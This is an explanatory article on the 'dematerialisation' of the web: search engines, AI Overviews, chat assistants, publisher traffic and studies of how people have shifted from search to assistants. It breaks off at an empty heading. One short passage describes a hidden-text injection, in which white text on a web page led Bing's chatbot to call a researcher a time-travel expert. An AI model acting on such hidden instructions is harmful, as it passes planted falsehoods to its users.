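# The dematerialisation of the web through chat interfaces

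## Web pages, search engines and generated answers

The dematerialisation of the web refers to a change in how people get information online. For about a quarter of a century, people typed a question into a search engine, received a list of links and opened one or more of the pages. Increasingly, they instead read a generated answer, which a language model writes in reply to the question. The answer may appear above the links in a search engine or in a conversation with a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Web pages still supply the material for the answer, but the reader no longer visits them.

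Publishers (anyone who puts original material on the web, from newspapers to Wikipedia, forums and personal sites) have long relied on search engines for visitors. Many say that generated answers now take those visits away. Google, which handles roughly nine in ten of the world's searches, replies that its answers help people search and send them on to useful pages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) describe both positions in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* and treat the disagreement as an empirical question.

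### Pages, links and the search index

A web page is a document with its own address, stored on a computer that stays connected to the internet. When someone enters the address, the browser requests the document and displays it. A hyperlink, or link, is text or a picture that contains the address of another page and opens that page when clicked. Tim Berners-Lee introduced this system in 1989 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. It had no central catalogue, so a reader could reach a page only by knowing its address or finding a link to it.

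In *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) trace how people have found sites on the web. Yahoo's staff compiled a directory by hand, but the web outgrew it during the 1990s, and search engines took over the job with software. A crawler is a program that visits a public page, stores information about it, then follows its links to other pages and repeats the process. The stored information forms the search index, and Google says its own covers hundreds of billions of pages. Somewhat like the index of a book, it records which pages deal with which words and subjects, so the search engine can respond to a query from its own records without visiting the live web.

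With so many pages to choose from, the order of search results matters. Google, which launched in 1998, became known for PageRank, a method that scored each page by the links to it from other pages. Google combined this score with a comparison of the page's words and the query, so among pages on the same subject, those that many other pages linked to tended to rank higher.

For years the results page was mainly that list. Each entry had a linked title, the site's address and a line or two of text from the page. Advertisements stood above or beside the entries, and companies bid at auction to appear there for particular queries. The search engine ranked the entries, but users chose which to open and could try another if they distrusted the first. An organic click is a click on an unpaid link to an outside website. Some searches ended without one even then, because Google showed the weather,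 sums and short facts directly, and its "featured snippets" quoted a passage from a single page above the list. A zero-click search is one after which the user opens no outside website, and such searches existed before generated answers.

### What publishers received in return

To index a page, a search engine has to copy it. Most publishers allowed this, and many worked hard to make it easier, because the search engine sent people back to them. Visits that come through a link on another service are called referral traffic. No contract set the terms of this exchange. Google tells site owners in its documentation that it accepts no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking, and that it does not guarantee it will crawl or show any particular page.

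The value of a visit depended on the site. A recipe site could earn a small sum by showing the visitor advertisements. A newspaper could let the visitor read an article or two and then offer a subscription. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but each visit shows an edit link to someone who may be able to correct the article. On forums, many of the people who answer questions first came to ask one. Even a large site can depend heavily on search. Wikipedia receives more than 130 billion page views a year, and industry reports that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite attribute 70 to 80 per cent of its traffic to organic search.

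Search engines earned their money on the results page, before the reader reached a publisher's site. Search advertising brought in $102.9 billion in the United States in 2024, nearly 40 per cent of the country's internet advertising revenue. As long as the results page consisted mostly of links, one search could benefit both the search engine and the publisher. The search engine sold the advertisement beside the link, and the publisher gained a reader, but only if somebody clicked the link.

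### What a language model does

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. To write, the system selects one of the probable words, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, hundreds of times for a long answer. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from web pages, and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Further training makes it respond to questions with answers. After the words "cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator for", the model will assign a high probability to "three" or "four" and a very low one to "purple", because its training text contained many sentences about leftovers.

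Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone. The figure for rice comes from many texts, each of which shifted the model's parameters slightly, so there is generally no single page the system could credit for it. If asked for a source, the model may even produce a plausible title for a page that does not exist. Parametric knowledge also stops at the date of the training text, so a model working from it alone cannot report this morning's news.

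With retrieval, the system searches for pages and places text from them in the model's input alongside the question before the model writes. Google's guide for website owners calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. For Google's own summaries, the model receives snippets from the ranked search results, according to company documentation quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026). The answer can be current and can link to pages, but the model still composes it word by word from probabilities, so a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the linked page supports it.

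### Chatbots, answer engines and agents

People use "chatbot", "AI assistant" and "AI agent" more or less interchangeably, although the systems differ a good deal in what they can do. Rondina and colleagues sort them into three levels. Each level includes the abilities of the one before and leaves the user less to do.

A chatbot without web access answers only from the knowledge stored in its parameters during training, as the first public version of ChatGPT did in 2022. Users who want to check an answer have to run a separate search, because the chatbot gives them no page to open.

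An answer engine, such as Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, retrieves current web pages and has a model write an answer from them, usually with citations. The engine searches and compares pages before the user sees anything. The user can then choose whether to open a cited page, a step that was always part of using an ordinary list of links. Rondina and colleagues consider this development a change in kind in how people reach online content.

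A task-executing agent also acts on other sites, for example by filling in a form, booking a table or buying something. The user states a goal, perhaps approves the outcome, and may never see the site where the transaction took place. Google's guide describes agents that work through a browser and find what they need by analysing screenshots of a page or inspecting its code. Rondina and colleagues judge that the deployment of such agents is at an early stage. Some products complete only part of the task. The booking function described in Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026) gathers prices and availability for, say, a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night, then gives the user a link to finish the booking with the provider. For a few trades, such as home repair and pet care, Google offers to telephone businesses for the user.

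The same product can work at all three levels, so the level depends on the request as well as the product. A chat assistant may explain a point of grammar from parametric knowledge, look up last night's football results on the web and, with permission, fill a shopping basket.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview is a generated summary that Google places above the organic links on its ordinary results page for some searches. It links to a limited set of sources. Google made these summaries part of the default search page for users in the United States in May 2024, and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that people choose to open ChatGPT, whereas an AI Overview appears in a search they were already making, and some of them may not realise that a machine wrote it.

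Many searches produce no AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company shows one when it judges that a summary would usefully add to the ordinary results and has high confidence in the summary's quality. It tries to withhold AI Overviews on highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and they may be missing for breaking news. Google does not publish the exact criteria. Xu and colleagues sent more than 55,000 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and found that queries phrased as questions produced AI Overviews far more often than other queries.

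AI Mode is Google's separate conversational interface, which by default responds to every search with a generated answer. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as having its own tab, next to those for images, videos and shopping. Users get prose with supporting links instead of a ranked list. The system runs several related searches for each question and keeps the context for follow-up questions. In Google's example, a user who has asked for a comparison of cats and dogs can then ask "Which one lives longer?" and get an answer about cats and dogs. Google started testing AI Mode with paying subscribers in March 2025 and opened it to all US users that May, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on search and advertising.

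AI Overviews and AI Mode have since become less distinct. From May 2026 a user could type a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with the context intact. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported in November that the new model also handles the hardest AI Overview questions. Google is still changing the layout. That same month Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, described a test page without the AI Mode tab or the follow-up box. About two weeks later, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) described a home-page button that switches between ordinary Search and AI Mode. Measurements from 2024 or 2025 therefore apply to a somewhat different product from the one people use now.

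### One question by two routes

Suppose someone wants to know how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator. An older-style results page gives her links to government agencies, a university and some food websites, and she has to pick. The pages disagree. Iowa State University Extension, a public advice service, gives four to six days. *Leftovers and Food Safety*, from the US Department of Agriculture, gives three to four days for leftovers in general and does not mention rice. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries allows two days for rice-based leftovers and four for other leftovers that people eat hot. *Rice*, from the British Food Standards Agency, sets the strictest limit, at 24 hours. That sheet is for restaurants and other food businesses, but Saga's *The foods you should never reheat*, an article for households, reports the same limit from the agency.

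If she opens only the first link, she learns one of these figures but not that there are others. If she opens several, she also learns the reason for the caution. Uncooked rice can contain bacterial spores that survive cooking. If the cooked rice cools slowly or stands at room temperature, the spores grow into bacteria that produce toxins, which reheating does not destroy. How long the rice stood before refrigeration therefore matters too, and the British sheet's advice is to chill it within one hour. She may also find things she was not looking for. Chowhound's *How Long Is Rice Good For In The Fridge* suggests using the leftovers in rice pudding or fried rice, and reports that the Department of Agriculture's own FoodKeeper app allows four to six days, longer than the department's advice on leftovers. Each page she opens also counts as a visit for its publisher.

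Now she types the same question and an AI Overview appears. It might read, to invent an example, "Cooked rice keeps for three to four days in the refrigerator if you chill it within two hours. Reheat it until it is steaming hot." Small link icons accompany the text, and the list of results starts further down the screen. She gets a usable figure within seconds without having to choose a site. She cannot tell from this answer that the authorities in two other countries advise a shorter time, or that the figure comes from a page about leftovers of every kind. A fuller generated answer could compare the conflicting figures and explain the spores, which would inform her better than any one of the pages that give only a number.

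She can still open a cited page, which gives its publisher a visitor much as before. She can also type "what if it stood out overnight?" and continue in AI Mode, which keeps rice as the subject. If she closes the window instead, a crawler has visited the pages that supplied the figure, but she hasn't. A chatbot without web access could have given her much the same sentence, with no link to follow.

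## The argument that generated answers replace the page

The argument consists of four claims. The reader receives new text instead of an existing document. The system chooses among the sources, which used to be the reader's job. The sources become links that show where the material came from but that the reader doesn't have to open. The company that runs the system keeps the reader's attention and the money it brings in.

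Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A featured snippet may keep readers on the results page even though its text is copied word for word from an existing document. Someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise a particular report has chosen the source, but the summary is still new text. Someone checking the dose of a medicine may open every cited page, so the publishers get visits even though a system chose the pages. Publishers can also earn money without visits, since OpenAI pays several newspaper groups to use their articles, according to Brookings' *Connecting the dots* (2024).

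The intermediary may also lose advertising revenue even if it keeps readers' attention, and would then have to find a new way to earn from that attention. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, notes that advertisements beside search results brought in nearly $200 billion of the $350 billion that Google's parent company earned in 2024. He expects automated shopping assistants, if they become popular, to reduce demand for those advertisements.

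### The word "dematerialisation"

"Dematerialisation" describes this change but is not an established technical term. Other writers use different terms, some of which seem to contradict each other. Rondina and colleagues write of growing intermediation, because a company's system now stands between the reader and the publisher. Brookings describes AI as cutting out the middleman, because the reader can reach a conclusion without visiting the websites that support it. Both are right, because the system has replaced the publisher's site as the intermediary between the reader and the fact.

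The French word *dématérialisation* appeared in a related sense some years earlier. In *L'intelligence artificielle, nouvelle interface utilisateur ?*, an article for the Annales des Mines, Georget (2018) applied it to the way people operate computers. He wrote that graphical interfaces were giving way to conversation, in messaging apps or with voice assistants such as Alexa. He worked for Botfuel, which built chatbots, and most of his examples were services such as customer support, ordering a pizza or betting on sport. He mentioned analysts who considered chatbots the greatest threat to search, and he thought a chatbot should ideally arrive at a single result, which a search engine never does. But he was describing the disappearance of on-screen menus and buttons, not web pages losing their readers.

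"Dematerialisation" is also a figurative term, since a web page was never a solid object and generated answers depend on a great deal of equipment. Rondina and colleagues point out that AI agents need more computing power than search engines, and that the data centres they run in also consume water for cooling.

### Five intermediaries compared

Rondina and colleagues ask whether AI systems differ in kind from earlier intermediaries or only go further in the same direction. They compare five intermediaries, starting with the domain name system, which translates a name such as example.com into a computer's numerical address. Search engines and social media came later, followed by "super apps" such as China's WeChat, which combines messaging, payments, shopping and government services in one program. The fifth is AI agents, a term the paper uses for chatbots and answer engines as well as agents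 that carry out tasks.

The comparison has six dimensions: who selects the source or service, whether the user can tell where the material came from, what form the exchange takes, whether the output already existed, how the intermediary earns money, and who sets the rules. An intermediary differs in kind from its predecessors if it introduces a new arrangement on at least one dimension, and in degree if it only intensifies existing ones. The table summarises the results, with an asterisk wherever Rondina and colleagues find a new arrangement.

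| | Domain names | Search engines | Social media | Super apps | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | User names the destination | User picks from a ranked list* | User picks from a feed without having asked for anything* | User picks among services the app admits* | System makes the selection* |
| Source | Not applicable | Each result names its source* | Posts carry an author's profile | App identifies each service | Citations only if the system retrieves pages* |
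| Exchange | A third party looks up the address* | Keywords in, list out | Browsing a feed | Using services inside the app | User states a goal in ordinary language* |
| Output | Existing address | Existing documents | Existing posts | Predefined services | Newly generated text* |
| Income | Registration fees | Advertising auctions and user data* | Advertising and user data | Commissions on transactions* | Subscriptions and fees, partly for material absorbed in training* |
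| Rules | Public institutions with several interest groups* | One company, with later antitrust scrutiny* | Companies, with some new legal duties | Company controls which services may enter* | Company, with few dedicated laws so far |

AI agents change every dimension except the rules, which companies already set for search and social media. Rondina and colleagues trace the five changes to two novelties. One is that the output is generated. Domain names, search engines, feeds and super apps lead to things that already exist, whereas a language model composes text that need not match any document. An answer drawn from knowledge stored in the model's parameters therefore has no particular source to credit, and a developer can earn money from material used in training without sending its publisher any visitors.

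The other novelty is that the intermediary selects the content. The ranking on a results page may steer the user strongly, but she still has to choose a link to reach the content. With an AI agent, she states what she wants and receives a finished response or transaction, along with any links, which she doesn't need to open.

The test is easy to pass. In the paper's own scoring, all five intermediaries pass it, social media with one new arrangement and search engines with four. Rondina and colleagues accept that the count proves little and base their argument on the two novelties, but these do not apply equally to every product. Every chatbot generates its output, but only a task-executing agent takes over the whole interaction. A person who sees an AI Overview can still scroll past it and choose from the list of results below.

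The paper is a review without new data. Rondina and colleagues picked cases that show harm, and they describe their account as "asymmetric by design". TIM, an Italian telecommunications company, paid for the work and employs two of the five authors. The comparison makes a good case that the reader receives a new kind of text and that the system does more of the choosing. It is weaker on where attention and money go. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate AI's effect on publishers' traffic from other causes, such as an earlier fall in visits from social media.

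### Links, writers and readers

The argument also has a cultural side. In *A linkless internet*, Jennings describes links as "preserved trails of connected ideas". When the author of a page about bread links to a page about yeast, she leaves a record that one subject led her to the other. Jennings traces this idea to philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. David Hume held in 1748 that thoughts follow one another through resemblance, contiguity, or cause and effect. In his examples, a portrait brings to mind the person, one room in a building raises questions about the next, and a wound makes us think of pain. Scroll.in recounts that in 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk machine, the memex, whose users would join documents into such trails. Early plans for the web had a similar purpose.

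Jennings argues that language models abstract the information from all these pages and present it in summaries without sources. This describes chatbots without web access better than answer engines, which do supply links. But software adds those links to indicate where a statement may have come from, so they don't reflect an author's judgement that two subjects belong together. The links that authors made remain on the original pages, where only visitors see them. Someone who looked up the rice and closed the tab never followed such links, so how much readers lose depends on how often they did.

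Schneier and Donath (2024) focus more on writers in *It's the End of the Web as We Know It*. They define publishing as connecting writers to an audience, which makes Google's search engine a publisher. Someone who searches for how to fix a broken headlight gets a list of sites and videos that other people made, whereas a language model gives her instructions without connecting her to those people. They lose income, but Schneier and Donath give more weight to the lost contact with an audience. Many people write an essay or careful hiking directions because they want to have an effect on someone, so payments from AI companies would not replace what they lose. Schneier and Donath expect that people may eventually stop writing for the open web, but this is a forecast about incentives and needs its own evidence.

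They also see a danger in letting the system choose the sources, because this gives anyone who wants to influence readers a reason to write for the system. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl put a note on his website, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. People could not see the note, but Bing's chatbot soon described him that way.

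Still, the relation between writer and reader was hardly direct before generated answers. Schneier and Donath describe how writers padded their pages after a rumour spread that Google rewarded the time people spent on them. This may be why so many online recipes begin with long reminiscences. A cook who gets the ingredients from a generated answer loses contact with the writer, but also avoids several paragraphs written for Google.

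### Search engines already showed extracts

One objection is that this began before language models, with the direct answers and featured snippets that search engines displayed. At first, people had to write each type of direct answer by hand, so only popular questions had one. In *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail*, Bernstein, Teevan and colleagues (2012) proposed a way to cover thousands of rarer questions. In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020) observed that users seemed to prefer direct answers, but argued that the drawbacks were greater than they appeared.

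Defenders of the argument can reply that a featured snippet is traceable to its page, whereas a generated answer may contain a statement found in none of its sources. Generated answers are also available for almost any question, including rare ones that nobody would have prepared an answer for.

This reply is good on accuracy and credit but weaker on the claim about attention. When a snippet satisfied the reader, the publisher lost the visit, even though the snippet quoted the page word for word. Search engines were already reducing visits to publishers' pages this way, and generated answers do the same for many more questions.

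### The Google News precedent

Publishers have previously made a similar complaint about news aggregators. Google News collects headlines from many outlets and shows each with a short extract and a link. Economists distinguish two possible effects of such a service. One is substitution, in which people read the extracts and skip the newspapers. The other is market expansion, in which the aggregator leads people to articles and outlets they would not otherwise have found. Several disputes between Google and publishers allowed researchers to see which effect was larger.

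In December 2009, during contract negotiations, Google News stopped showing articles from the Associated Press, an American news agency, for about seven weeks. Yahoo News continued to carry them. Chiou and Tucker (2015), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, compared the sites that people opened immediately after leaving each aggregator. After the articles disappeared, the odds that a Google News user went next to a news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28 per cent relative to Yahoo News. The articles had apparently been prompting people to read further. The estimate is imprecise, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and covers only the next site a person opened, not an outlet's total traffic.

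Spain provided a larger test when a new law required aggregators to pay for links and extracts, a fee publishers could not waive. Google closed its Spanish news service on 16 December 2014. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) found that daily visits to Spanish news outlets then fell by between 8 and 14 per cent compared with outlets in countries that kept the service. Smaller outlets lost more. An earlier version of the study (2016) also reported a 14 per cent fall in direct visits, in which readers go straight to a newspaper's site. If Google News had been taking these readers away, its closure should have increased direct visits. Calzada and Gil suggest that the aggregator had made people more aware of the outlets.

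Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, studied the same closure using individuals' browsing records. They matched each Google News user with a non-user who read the same kinds and amounts of news after the closure, then compared their reading before it. They concluded that losing Google News cut its users' total news reading by about 20 per cent and their page views on publishers' sites by 10 per cent. Small publishers bore most of the loss. Large publishers' total page views stayed about the same, with more views of their home pages and fewer of their articles. The sample contained only people who browsed with Microsoft products, and Microsoft supported the research, but Calzada and Gil reached a similar figure with different data.

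Researchers disagree about who gains most from an aggregator. *Competing for attention on digital platforms* (Meyer, 2024) found that outlets with larger scale and broader coverage had an advantage, whereas the Spanish studies found that small outlets did. On total visits, the evidence from Google News mostly contradicts the publishers who accused it of taking their readers, and some of them seem to have recognised this. In October 2014, Google began showing shorter extracts from German publishers that refused to supply their material free. Axel Springer's outlets lost about 8 per cent of their visits, and the company soon accepted Google's terms.

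Rondina and colleagues reply that an aggregator displays existing articles under their authors' names and links to them, while a generated answer may correspond to no article at all. That explains a difference in credit better than a difference in visits, which probably depends more on how much the reader gets without clicking. Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments*, varied the length of the extracts in a Swiss mobile news aggregator and found that the more information it displayed about an article, the less likely people were to open the article. A generated answer tries to provide everything the reader asked for, so by this reasoning it should lead fewer people to click through than a headline does.

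Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Google News had displayed the Associated Press articles at some length, and Chiou and Tucker still found that the articles led people to other news sites. A news story can also make people want to know more, which a storage time for rice does not. The Google News studies justify distrusting predictions of lost traffic until someone has measured it, but they are a poor substitute for measuring how generated answers affect clicks.

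### Links beside the answer

Google and other companies stress that their answers contain links, so readers can still reach the publisher. Rondina and colleagues reply that a citation doesn't restore the reader's choice, because the system has already selected the sources and written the text. MacKenzie compares the cited sources to the further reading at the end of a textbook chapter, which people know they should read and probably won't. He writes that an older search engine "took you outside itself", and this may have prompted people to judge what they found. In *Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi says he has to teach his students always to open the source, and he doubts that many people do.

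These claims about how people behave are plausible, but they are impressions. An optional link is still useful to someone who wants to check a claim, and a summary may help her work out which page she needs. Rondina and colleagues concede that retrieval and better citation may restore part of the lost attribution, but they see no comparable remedy for answers from parametric knowledge. The claim that sources have become optional is therefore sound as a description of the design, but whether people treat them as irrelevant depends on how often they click.

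### People who want the fact

Vardi also states the plainest objection, which is that people typically want information and web pages are only a means of getting it. A driver who wants to balance her car's wheels has no particular wish to visit a page about wheel balancing. Search researchers call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves the results page without clicking because the answer there was enough. *Beyond accurate answers* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) raises the possibility that good abandonment distorts click rates as a measure of how well a search system works, since a missing click can mean that the search succeeded.

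Generated answers may help most where search is difficult. Georget observed that search engine users have to work out how to clarify an ambiguous query themselves, whereas a chatbot can ask them what they mean. Someone who doesn't know the name of a broken part can describe "the rubber ring round the washing machine door" and learn that it is the door seal. Georget expected conversation to require almost no learning, though he was describing the promise of a product his company sold. Rondina and colleagues, who set out to document harms, also accept that these systems save work and that people without expertise can use them.

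One reply is that a reader can find things on a page that she did not know to ask about, as happened with some of the pages on cooked rice. Another, from Vardi himself, is that if people no longer visit pages, those who write them have less reason to continue, and language models lose the material they learn from.

Neither reply shows that the reader made a mistake. A fuller generated answer could have told her the same things, and a single visit does not affect whether anyone writes about food safety. She can be better off with the answer even if all four claims are true. The missing visit harms the publisher, and it harms later readers only if publishers produce less as a result.

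## How far people have moved from search to assistants

User figures for chat assistants include only people who choose to open one, not those who see a generated answer during an ordinary Google search. The second group may well be larger, since people don't have to change their habits to see these answers.

### People who choose an assistant

OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than one billion active users by July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early December it reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg). The weekly figure had been 900 million in February. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). A billion is easier to reach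 in a monthly count, which includes people who opened the app only once in four weeks. The two totals cannot be added together, because about 40 per cent of people who used assistants used more than one, according to the browsing data in Firullo's *Beyond Search* (2026).

Many of these users are not looking anything up. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Tech Digest reported that people were seeking information in 24 per cent of conversations in the final month, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Practical guidance and writing were the other large categories. ChatGPT probably competes with search engines more than the 24 per cent suggests, because a request for help with a dripping tap could count as practical guidance, though many people would once have typed it into Google.

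In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly a fifth of Google's volume (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI counts each question that makes ChatGPT search the web, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*. This excludes questions ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training, such as the meaning of a word, although people look up words on Google too. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

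The count also depends on how OpenAI sets up the product. The share of sessions in which ChatGPT searched the web varied between 15 and 66.3 per cent from October 2024 to February 2026, according to figures from the marketing software company Semrush reported in MediaPost. OpenAI released several models during that time. If a new model searches the web more readily, the number of search-like queries rises even if people ask the same questions.

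Assistants are still a minor source of news. The University of Oxford says its Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets each year. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent in 2025. Only 1 per cent of people call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. Press Gazette noted that the growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while use in Britain and the United States did not rise. People use generative AI much more for other things. An earlier survey by the institute in six countries found that weekly use for any purpose had risen from 18 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025.

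The heaviest news consumers are the most likely to ask chatbots about the news. Each week 18 per cent of them do so, compared with 7 per cent of people who get news once a day. The most common use is asking follow-up questions, which 42 per cent of users mentioned. Both findings suggest that chatbots mostly supplement other news sources for now. However, the survey question covered only standalone chatbots, so these figures do not include news read in AI Overviews.

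### People who meet the answer on Google

By March 2026 Google had extended AI Overviews to every market in the Reuters Institute's survey except France. Given Google's share of the search market, most people who search the web in those countries probably see one sometimes. Even an exact count of these people wouldn't be comparable to ChatGPT's user figures, because it would include those who scrolled straight past the summary.

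Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, treats the old and new forms of search as one product. In July 2026 he told investors that people were adopting "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews and AI Mode (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). In October he said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years, and he credited the company's investment in AI (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). He also said that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Search revenue grew by 12 per cent in the third quarter, down from 19 per cent in the first.

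So people are not leaving Google, but the growth in its searches is poor evidence that they still choose pages from lists of links. Someone who asks three follow-up questions in AI Mode may add three queries to Google's total without opening a page.

### Users, queries and time

Suppose a student makes twenty Google searches a day. A few months after she starts using ChatGPT, she makes fifteen searches and has one ten-minute conversation with it each day. Google and OpenAI each count her as a daily user, so by that measure she has added an assistant and given up nothing. By number of queries, Google has lost a quarter of her searches. If each search takes half a minute, she now spends more time on ChatGPT than on Google. None of these measures shows whether the conversation replaced the five missing searches or helped with an essay she would never have used Google for.

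Figures for France show how much the choice of measure matters. Médiamétrie, the company that measures French audiences, found that 28.1 million people, or 44 per cent of the population, used a chatbot each month in 2025. Only 7.1 million used one daily, although that was nearly three and a half times as many as a year before. Médiamétrie's *The New Rules of the Game* compares this with nearly 40 million daily visitors to search engines. In *2025, a year of stabilization amid political tension*, the journalist Emmanuel Torregano (2026) read the company's results as a year of consolidation in which the predicted collapse of search engines did not happen. The visitor figures support his reading, but they would still include the student in the example, however many searches she had given up. Médiamétrie also found that the gap between search engines and chatbots was narrowing among young people,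 particularly in time spent.

France is also unusual because Google had not introduced AI Overviews there, so French people who kept searching in 2025 were mostly still getting conventional results from Google. In the United States, a steady number of visitors to search engines would be weaker evidence that people had kept their old habits.

### Searches before and after adoption

To find out whether assistants replace searches, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Several have used data from Comscore, a company that records the desktop browsing of a large panel of American households. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) looked at 2022 and 2023, when almost all chatbots had no web access. Among more than a million panel members, they identified 2,041 who used a chatbot at least once a week for three weeks running, and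 treated the first of those weeks as the date of adoption. They compared these people with others who adopted later, because people who never adopt a chatbot may differ in other ways. They also adjusted for how active each person was online, estimated from their email, shopping and news browsing.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) repeats the comparison with 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT between October 2024 and July 2025, when OpenAI was opening its web search to more users. The table gives the estimated change in weekly searches on Google, Bing and other conventional search engines.

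| | Padilla and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Shi and colleagues, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average before adoption | 32.7 searches a week | 35.3 searches a week |
| First weeks | +18.4 (weeks 0–2) | +8.8 (weeks 0–3) |
| Next four months | No clear change (weeks 3–19) | −5.7 (weeks 4–19) |
| Later | −7.1 (weeks 20–47) | −13.8 (weeks 20–30) |

The later declines were about 22 per cent in the first study and 39 per cent in the second. In the earlier data, searches containing a question word fell by a third. Searches for only a website's name showed no statistically clear change, which makes sense because chatbots at the time did not supply links.

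Padilla and colleagues found no fall in browsing overall or on the 500 busiest sites. Page requests to all other sites fell by 26 per cent. Requests to the 4.5 million least visited sites, which together received about a quarter of the traffic, fell by 42 per cent. Small sites depend more on people finding them through search, so a fall in searches could plausibly hurt them most.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in searches is less than 1 to about 43 per cent, and the 26 per cent fall for smaller sites is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The school year may also explain part of the result. Every observation from week 20 onwards falls between late April and the autumn of 2023, so a student who started using ChatGPT in the winter would have reached that point around the summer holidays. Comparing them with later adopters removes this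 effect only if both groups had the same share of students. Visits to learning management systems such as Canvas, where teachers post coursework, also fell, and a chatbot is not an obvious substitute for these systems. Padilla and colleagues argue that a hidden cause is unlikely because it would have to leave searches unchanged for about five months and then reduce them sharply. They also found no effect when they assigned adoption dates at random, and similar results when they left out the earliest adopters. These checks make a general seasonal trend less likely, but a summer break among students could still produce such a delay.

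Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Search*, a preliminary draft based on Comscore data from 2019 to 2024. Using the same three-week definition of adoption, they found that people visited more websites after taking up an assistant and kept using search engines. Searches also rose briefly, which they took as a sign that assistants can complement search. Both sides could be right, since the table shows searches rising in the first weeks and falling only later. Someone can also visit a wider range of sites while making fewer searches.

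Shi and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the later decline. Someone who starts looking for a job, for example, may take up ChatGPT and search more in the same week, then search less once the job hunt is over. They therefore also studied a change whose timing households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT.

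After the change, the first group used ChatGPT more, but its conventional searches did not detectably change overall. Households that had searched relatively little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36 per cent, while those that had searched more showed no clear change. This may be because heavy searchers more often used search engines to reach social media, and a generated answer cannot replace watching a video or joining a discussion.

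The 36 per cent figure needs caution. The lighter searchers gained only about one extra ChatGPT session every nine weeks, so each would have had to replace more than thirty searches. Web access may also have made their existing sessions more useful, and they may have used ChatGPT on their phones, which the panel does not cover. Even so, the effect looks large for such a small change in use.

The share of households in the panel that searched Google stayed near 49 per cent over the ten months, while the share that used ChatGPT rose from 4.6 per cent to a peak of almost 8 per cent. Google was already showing AI Overviews to American users, and Shi and colleagues counted searches with these overviews as conventional searches. Households may therefore have opened fewer pages even if they searched as much as before.

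## How an answer is built from web pages and which sources it uses

To answer a question, an answer engine decides whether to search the web, writes its own queries, fetches and ranks pages, passes text from them to the model, and adds links to the model's text. Companies publish little about these steps.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs, the connections that programmers use. ChatGPT's API returned the search queries the model had written and a ranked list of the pages found. The experiment used small, cheap models, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

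### From the question to a list of pages

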